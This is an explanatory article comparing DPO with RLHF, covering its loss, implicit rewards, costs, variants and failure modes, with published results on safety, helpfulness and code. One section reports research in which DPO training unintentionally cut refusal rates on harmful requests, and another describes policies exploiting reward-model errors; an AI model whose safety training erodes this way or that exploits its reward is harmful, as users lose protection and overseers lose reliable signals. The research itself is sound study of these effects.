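The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 1/55 as probable. The margin between their implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.6), or 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, or 0.44. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

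In this example, the rejected response is still far more probable under the policy than the chosen one (log-probabilities of −99 and −118), perhaps because it is shorter. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference model, so it would be the same if the chosen response had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 8.

### Which pairs count most

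The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both effects are scaled by β times a weight equal to 1 minus the modelled probability of the observed preference. In the worked example the weight is 0.35. If the changes in the example were reversed, so that the policy had moved towards the rejected response, the margin would be −0.6 and the weight 0.65. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

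The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight, and on a summarisation task the model repeated the word "when" over and over. A response's log-probability can fall without limit, so a constant push downwards eventually damages the model's language in general.

### What β does

DPO uses β, rather than a separate penalty in the loss, to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. β sets how much the log-probabilities must change to express a given preference. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires a reward difference of log 9, or about 2.2. To produce this, the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference must differ by 22 when β = 0.1, but only by 4.4 when β = 0.5, so the higher β keeps the policy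 closer to the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and said they had barely tuned it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but notes that the best value depends on the model and the data. β gives less direct control in DPO over how far the policy drifts on responses outside the dataset, because DPO trains only on the dataset's responses, whereas RLHF measures divergence on responses the policy generates during training.

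### The implicit reward

The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the policy's *implicit reward* for a response y. In the worked pair it is 0.2 for the chosen response and −0.4 for the rejected one. The subtitle of the original DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this quantity. A developer can compute the implicit reward for any text by running the policy and the reference model over that text, and can use the reward to rank responses to the same prompt.

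This form does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one that can be written as an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. In the three-response example, that function gives A, B and C rewards of −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33 instead of 1, 2 and 0.

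A positive implicit reward means that a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, but the response may still be bad. Implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable, because the missing constant differs from prompt to prompt. Any policy, however poor, is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that training has captured what people want. Whether it has depends on the preference data and on how well the policy generalises to responses outside it.

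The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice, whereas PPO-based RLHF treats each token as a separate decision. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) shows that DPO can also be derived token by token. The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the paper finds that training can to some extent assign credit or blame to particular tokens, although the data only label whole responses. It also reports better responses from a DPO-trained model when searching among several likely continuations instead of choosing one token at a time.

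### What DPO saves

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, compare the models that each method has to run. For the example model, with every model the same size and every weight of the policy trainable, the memory comes to:

| Method | Models trained | Frozen models | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, critic | Reward, reference | 288 GB |
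| RLHF with GRPO | Policy | Reward, reference | 160 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO, reference computed in advance | Policy | None | 128 GB |

The last row is possible because neither the reference model nor the responses change during training. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, save two log-probabilities per pair and then unload the model. The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published takes these log-probabilities as an input. For the 170,000 pairs in one of their datasets, the saved values would take up about 1.4 MB.

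DPO uses less memory than PPO mainly because it has no critic, but GRPO has no critic either. DPO's advantage over GRPO is mainly that it doesn't generate text during training. A policy needs 500 sequential passes to write a 500-token response, but it can process an existing response of that length in one pass.

DPO also needs less computation. Besta and colleagues count a backward pass as about two forward passes. On that basis, if the models are the same size, PPO needs the equivalent of about ten forward passes for each response: one to generate it, three to assess it with the reward, reference and critic models, and six to train the policy and the critic. DPO needs four, three to train the policy and one to run the reference model. If training goes over the data three times, computing the reference model's outputs once in advance cuts DPO's total for each response from twelve to ten.

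Measured memory savings can be smaller than the table suggests. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) measured 41.4 GB per GPU for PPO and 27.5 GB, or 34% less, for another method that trains only the policy and keeps two frozen models loaded. DPO keeps only one frozen model loaded, so it should save at least as much.

The computing time for a DPO run depends heavily on the set-up. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model took about 76 hours on four A100s, an older type of data-centre processor. That run made three passes over the data and used only four pairs per update. A run in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took 5 hours on six newer B200s. Its developers had cut the maximum text length from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens, which kept 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times as fast.

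DPO also has fewer settings to tune. The only one in its loss is β, while PPO adds the clipping range, how the critic is trained and how responses are sampled, among others. The learning rate still matters a lot. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO spread only after practitioners discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. The 8-billion-parameter run above used a peak of 0.0000005.

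### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a small model had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method met the RLHF objective. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

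The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither model had seen in training, although both usually lost to the human-written summaries.

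The third task, dialogue, provided no real comparison between DPO and PPO, because the only PPO model available to the researchers did no better than the untrained base model. They instead compared DPO with generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method with a fraction of the computation during generation. These results were good evidence that DPO was a simple method that worked, but weaker evidence of how it compares with well-tuned PPO on large models.

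Developers adopted DPO quickly. They used it to train Zephyr-β in October 2023, and later used DPO or one of its variants to train Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. The four best known each change a different part of it:

- *IPO* (identity preference optimisation) changes the shape of the loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never stops pushing a pair apart. IPO uses a squared loss, (margin − 1)² in the form given by *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025). A margin of 0.6 then has a loss of 0.16, a margin of 1 has none and a margin of 3 has a loss of 4. The aim is to avoid overfitting, especially where the data make preferences look more certain than they are.
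- *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) changes the data. It learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so it can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user, with no second response to compare.
- *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimisation) changes the training stages. It adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. It has no reference model.
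- *SimPO* (simple preference optimisation) changes the score. It drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token, so that a long response does not score worse merely for having more tokens. It also requires the chosen response to lead by a set margin.

Dropping the reference model saves 16 GB of memory for the example model, but computing the reference log-probabilities in advance saves the same amount. The reference model also limits how far the policy moves from it during training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that SimPO, which has no reference model, overfits if training runs to convergence, so a developer has to stop training early.

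As with variants of LoRA, variants of DPO are hard to compare fairly because part of a reported gain may come from more tuning. *SynPO* (2025) counts one setting to tune in each of the DPO and IPO losses, two in SimPO's and three in KTO's. When a method has more settings, researchers can try more combinations and have more chances to find a good result.

### Iterative and online DPO

Standard DPO is *offline*, meaning that it uses preference pairs created before training starts, often by a different model. As training changes the policy, its responses may become less like those in the dataset. Xiao and Zhu describe DPO as a form of offline reinforcement learning without exploration, since the policy never generates new responses and gets feedback on them.

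*Iterative DPO* collects new data between rounds of training. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and people, a reward model or a language-model judge pick the better ones. DPO then trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The latest policy often becomes the reference model for the next round. *Online DPO* generates and labels new pairs for each batch, so the data are always on-policy. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

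Both lose some of DPO's savings. Online DPO again requires generating responses during training, needs a labeller for the new pairs, and cannot compute the reference log-probabilities in advance. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller, the example model would need 160 GB of memory before activations, the same as with GRPO.

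## Where the equivalence of DPO and RLHF breaks down

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only if four conditions hold. People's preferences must fit the Bradley-Terry model, the preference data must cover the responses that matter, the language model must be able to represent the best policy, and training must find the minimum of the loss. Real training runs fully meet none of these conditions. Some failures harm both methods equally, while others harm mainly DPO or mainly RLHF.

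### Preferences that no score can explain

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, as Song, Swamy and colleagues note in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). Such preferences arise easily when people disagree. Suppose three raters rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues consider the model unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, as any large dataset must be. This failure harms both DPO and RLHF, because RLHF trains its reward model with the same formula.

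A different problem arises when a dataset records only one judgement per pair. Every preference then appears unanimous, and a probability of 100% requires an infinite gap between the two scores. As *Suan* (2026) notes, DPO's loss then has no minimum, whereas IPO's squared loss keeps the gap finite. The same problem affects the reward model in RLHF, but developers routinely clip or normalise its scores before reinforcement learning, which keeps them finite.

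### Responses outside the data

A preference dataset covers a tiny share of the possible responses, and the DPO loss does not directly constrain the rest. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy PPO can find by maximising a fully trained reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The reverse is false, as they showed with three responses and a dataset with one pair, in which A is preferred to B:

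| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Policy from PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability and response C none, and the only preference data ranks A above B. If the trained policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, so the policy can give 90% of its probability to C, which nobody has rated. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the best policy for a reward model multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves C at zero.

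Song and colleagues object that the example relies on a preference that is certain and an arbitrarily large error in DPO's implicit rewards, and they give a stronger version that needs neither. Suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by just 0.1. The difference between them is still right, so the loss is the same as if both were correct. With β = 0.1, A and B each have exp(−1), or 37%, of the probability they should have. The other 63% goes to C, which the reference model never produces.

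A reference probability of zero is also artificial, since a language model gives every response some probability. But the loss can leave C unconstrained even when all the reference probabilities are above zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) considers a dataset that contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss, whether their combined probability is 100% or 1%.

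In small experiments, DPO training drifts towards the strange solutions that its loss allows. It need not reach them, because it starts at the reference model and takes small steps. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's penalty for leaving the reference model limited the damage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained another small network on a single preference between two sequences, and DPO and IPO both moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

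Song and colleagues formalised this difference as a theorem. DPO has a performance guarantee only under *global coverage*, meaning that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. The guarantee weakens as C grows. There are about 10⁵¹ possible responses of ten tokens, so C would have to be at least that large, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. RLHF needs coverage only for policies close to the reference model, because it measures divergence on responses sampled from the policy. If the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence of the best policy cannot exceed 20. Even a policy within that limit can make some responses vastly more probable than they are under the reference model, so RLHF's guarantee may also be weak.

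The theorem suggests a remedy, which Song and colleagues call HyPO, that needs fairly few extra resources. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset, but also samples new responses from the policy during training and uses them, without labels, to measure and penalise divergence. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results, but it needs no reward model or critic.

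### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose that the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30 and the rejected one 0.20, and consider two possible results of training:

| Response | Before | Intended result | Displaced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
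| All others | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

In both results, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one rise tenfold, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But in the displaced result, the chosen response loses half its probability, and most of the probability lost by the pair goes to responses that the dataset doesn't cover.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they paraphrase it. But it can also make responses with the opposite meaning more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

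Their main experiment shows that this can weaken safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, with refusal as the only goal. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

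In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". This can backfire because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. To score a token, the model multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. Training on one pair of tokens moves the text's representation in the direction given by the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's.

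Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for agreement and one for mildness, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, −1) and "Yes" at (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the representation by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged (−2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0), lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. The two negative answers share most of their meaning, which largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains happens to favour "Yes". Because probabilities must add up to 1, "No" can lose probability to "Yes" even though its own score has not changed.

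For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) to measure how similar the two responses in a pair are. They add up the model's internal representations over each response, multiply the two totals as above, and subtract the chosen response's total multiplied by itself. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, groups with higher scores consistently produced more displacement. The number of characters or words that differed between the responses did not predict displacement.

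Filtering the pairs by this score can also prevent the fall in refusals. After training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the models refused more often than before DPO. This worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, although that term also prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. DPO also caused no displacement with a separate set of responses written by various other models and labelled by people. Using a model's own responses therefore does not prevent displacement if the two responses in a pair are too alike.

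Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs are useful if training handles them differently. On a general preference dataset, its method, MixDPO, did better than two methods that add a loss term to counter displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as hints about which direction is better instead of applying the DPO loss to them.

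### Why displacement is often harmless

Developers have trained many good assistants with DPO, so displacement cannot always be disastrous. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) found one reason by measuring how the probability of each token changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write the rest of it as readily as before.

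Some fall in probability is also expected. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO starts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward of those responses is then roughly the negative of a divergence between the reference model and the policy. This divergence starts at zero and cannot be negative, so the average reward has to fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. Song and colleagues add that if neither response in a pair is the best possible one, a good policy should make both less likely. Whether the policy then produces a better response depends on how well it generalises.

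Im and colleagues propose a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability. In the example above, the total was 0.50 before training, 0.48 in the intended result and 0.16 in the displaced one. The squared logarithm of the change is 0.002 for the intended result and 1.3 for the displaced one, so the penalty differs between two results that have the same DPO loss. In practice they first adjust the probabilities for length. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored over 20% higher in relative terms on a chat benchmark and over 9% higher on general benchmarks. The approach does not rely on a supervised term that always pushes the chosen response up.

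### When the policy cannot represent the best answer

The derivation of DPO assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest approximation to the true rewards that the model can express, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the dataset compares more often.

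Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable weight. Raising the weight makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. People prefer response 1, so DPO raises the weight, which also lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. RLHF with an accurate reward model lowers the weight instead. With β = 1, the results are:

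| Response | True reward | Starting model | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the model worse, even with unlimited accurate data, a reference model that covers every response and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons had been between responses 1 and 2, DPO would have moved the weight in the right direction.

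To correct this, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number for each response in the training data, which can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset, their method, AuxDPO, raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 25.4% to 39.3%, while DPO raised it only to 27.1%. It is uncertain how much of that gap comes from the problem in the example, because a model with 8 billion weights is far more flexible than the example's one-weight model.

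RLHF has a corresponding weakness, since its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a paper first released in 2025, work out which method wins if data are unlimited and optimisation is perfect:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
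| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either may win |

In the bottom-right case, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, but online DPO can then beat both. With an accurate reward model and a weak policy, however, online DPO sometimes does no better than ordinary DPO, even with carefully designed response sampling.

When the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy is more likely to be the weaker of the two. It has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward, while the reward model only scores finished responses. This favours RLHF, but the advantage disappears if the reward model is poor. Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better when they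 weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by freezing most of its layers.

### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, RLHF may also need fewer comparisons than DPO to learn the reward. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error proportional to (k log d)/n after n comparisons. DPO's error is proportional to d/n, because the policy's choice of first token also depends on what is likely to follow, and therefore on all d features. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

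That advantage requires a method of finding the relevant features that is generally too slow to use. For a practical method, Shi and colleagues can prove only that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the same example, this bound is better than DPO's rate only below about 14,500 comparisons. Their proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only from about d² comparisons, which is a million here. The theory therefore does not establish an advantage for practical methods, but their experiment suggests one. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer.

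### Why training on fresh responses helps

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, the policy can represent the solution, and optimisation is perfect. They then tried to reproduce these conditions by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preferences. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Online DPO used the same loss and settings as the first DPO run, so only the training pairs differed.

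Online DPO still won clearly, according to GPT-4o. This is puzzling, because the reward model had learned only from the original preferences, and the new pairs could not contain any further information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Online DPO may simply benefit from more training. But it beat ordinary DPO with the same number of updates.
- It may stay closer to the reference model. But both versions used the same form of regularisation.
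- More pairs may make the optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the result.
- Reward models may make better use of varied data. But online training still improved a DPO model when all the original data came from a single model.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple rule for judging, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under such rules, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. Two results support this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good as a large one at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues call this the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is weaker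 than a demonstration. The explanation implies that online training should help less on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further benefit of new human judgements in iterative DPO, where the labels reflect people's true preferences. As the policy improves, its responses come closer to those of the best policy, so each batch is more informative than the last. The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for any method limited to responses from the starting model. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take twice as many comparisons with iterative DPO and 100 times as many with a method limited in this way.

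This result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, large enough batches, a simple policy that can represent the best solution, and correct labels in every round. If a model rather than people does the labelling, the policy can learn that model's mistakes through repeated training.

### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

The further an RLHF policy moves from the reference model, the more it can exploit errors in its reward model. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. The reward model's score kept rising, but true quality rose only at first and then fell. It followed the formula

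quality = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training set.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each with seven values of β. They measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. With a low β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with IPO hardly showed it. Gao's formula fitted the results well, although a simple quadratic in d was about as good.

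The causes probably differ. In RLHF, training exploits errors in a separate reward model, so a better reward model or a stronger penalty can help. In DPO, the policy is its own reward model, so any error in how it generalises to responses outside the data directly changes its outputs. Fully minimising the loss, as the equivalence requires, is therefore a poor goal for DPO in practice, because getting closer to the minimum can make the model worse.

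Over-optimisation is hard to detect from the training statistics. In these experiments, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly were only weakly related to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for DPO's tendency to produce longer responses did not solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that, at a β of 0.01, all but one of the earlier variants it tested still over-optimised. Its own method uses importance sampling to give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce, and it maintained quality over several passes with much less divergence. With ordinary DPO, the safest course is to save several versions during the first pass and compare their responses.

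## How DPO-trained and RLHF-trained models behave

There are several theoretical reasons to expect DPO and RLHF to produce different models, but they don't establish how large the differences are or which behaviours they affect. A fair test would apply both methods to the same starting model, use the same preference data and tune each method with equal care. Few published experiments do all of this. Much of the newer evidence comes from following one model through its training stages, which shows how the model changed during DPO but not how RLHF would have changed it.

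### Safety and helpfulness on Llama 2

Xu and colleagues, whose three-response example shows how DPO can favour responses outside its data, published the best-known comparison in 2024. They trained Llama 2 7B, which is now an old model, with both DPO and RLHF. Their dataset, SafeRLHF, contains over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They counted the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models that were not used in training scored the results. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a chat model released with the dataset.

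| Method | Starting model had learned from | Preference pairs | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | General instructions | None | 41.6% | −2.6 |
| DPO | General instructions | All | 55.4% | −4.2 |
| DPO | The same, plus safe responses | All | 71.8% | −1.6 |
| DPO | The same, plus safe responses | All except those with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.5 |
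| DPO | The same, plus safe responses | Only those with one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.9 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | The same, plus safe responses | New responses, labelled by a reward model | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| PPO | General instructions | All | 99.5% | +1.7 |
| PPO | The same, plus safe responses | All | 99.6% | +4.5 |

With the same starting model and the same preference pairs, PPO produced far more safe responses than DPO. The rates were 99.5% for PPO and 55.4% for DPO with the weaker starting model, and 99.6% and 71.8% with the stronger one. DPO's 95.8% came from a better starting model and filtered data, so it isn't directly comparable with PPO's 99.5%.

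The filtering shows how much DPO depends on the pairs it trains on. A pair with two unsafe responses trains the model to prefer one unsafe response to another, and dropping such pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Dropping pairs with two safe responses raised safety again but made the model much less helpful, as one would expect, since those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the label. Iterative DPO then matched PPO on safety by training on fresh responses, but remained less helpful.

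PPO did modestly better than DPO on general dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with each method on 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's response won in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%.

Xu and colleagues probably did not tune PPO and DPO equally. They examined PPO's settings in detail, but for DPO they mainly varied the starting model and the data. Their PPO results depended heavily on these settings. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning and only 18.0% after their first version of PPO. Normalising the advantages, which measure how far rewards differ from expectation, brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model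 towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who had stopped at the first version would have concluded that PPO damages models, so reports that DPO beats PPO should also be checked for unequal tuning.

### Code that passes tests

The results were most lopsided in programming. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on two problem sets, APPS and the harder CodeContests. The APPS scores are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, they had the model write 1,000 programs per problem, ran these on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

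| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

These runs started from the same model but used different training data. Throughout training, PPO learned from test results on new programs the model wrote. Plain DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. On APPS, iterative DPO used five of the model's own programs per problem and took a correct solution from the dataset if all five failed. The reward also came from tests rather than people, so the experiment is better evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than about RLHF.

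The DPO model that scored zero wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Its training had evidently collapsed, perhaps through an extreme form of likelihood displacement, so its score is a poor guide to how DPO performs when training works. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while supervised fine-tuning solved 30.0%.

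### Five behaviours from one starting model

A later experiment controlled the data better and found much less difference in safety. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained one supervised model with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on the same mixture of general instructions and safety data. They also used PPO's reward model to select the best of 16 responses from the supervised model. Llama-3.1-70B judged the results and agreed with human experts on 98.4% of safety labels in a sample.

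The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused, on prompts like those in training and on two other datasets:

| Method | Similar to training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 responses | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
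| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO and PPO both stayed fairly safe on unfamiliar prompts, while ORPO and KTO did much worse. Over-refusal was at most 2.2% for DPO and 5.2% for PPO on any of three sets of harmless prompts, so neither stayed safe by refusing everything. Using a reward model to select among 16 responses helped much less than training did, because the original model hardly ever writes a refusal that could be selected.

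The choice of pairs may explain why DPO did so much better here than in the 2024 experiment. For safety training, Janiak and colleagues used only prompts with one safe and one unsafe response, the same filter that had raised DPO's score to 95.8% on Llama 2. They added general instruction pairs, which supply the information about helpfulness that the filter removes. With suitable pairs, DPO seems able to match PPO on safety without generating responses during training.

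The methods differed more on the other dimensions. DPO and KTO often gave longer answers than the supervised model, while PPO's were usually shorter. DPO's longer answers helped when it refused a harmful request, because it was more likely to add guidance or a legitimate alternative, but they were wordy for ordinary questions. PPO best balanced brevity with constructive refusals.

All the methods were about equally factual on familiar prompts, and DPO and KTO did best on unfamiliar ones. In most of these tests, the judge assessed both accuracy and completeness against a reference answer. Longer answers are more likely to be complete, so part of DPO's and KTO's lead may reflect length rather than truthfulness. Combined diversity scores, based on 16 responses per prompt, hardly differed between methods. By one of the three measures in those scores, which compares the meaning of the responses,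 variety fell after every kind of preference training except ORPO.

This study trained DPO and PPO on the same data and from the same starting model, but may not have tuned them equally. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's divergence penalty because over-refusal rose steeply when the policy moved further from the reference. They report no similar adjustment for DPO. The ranking also may not carry over to current models, because the starting model was the original LLaMA-7B from 2023. It was pretrained on less than a tenth as much text as Llama 3.1 and, unlike most models that developers now fine-tune, had no prior safety training.

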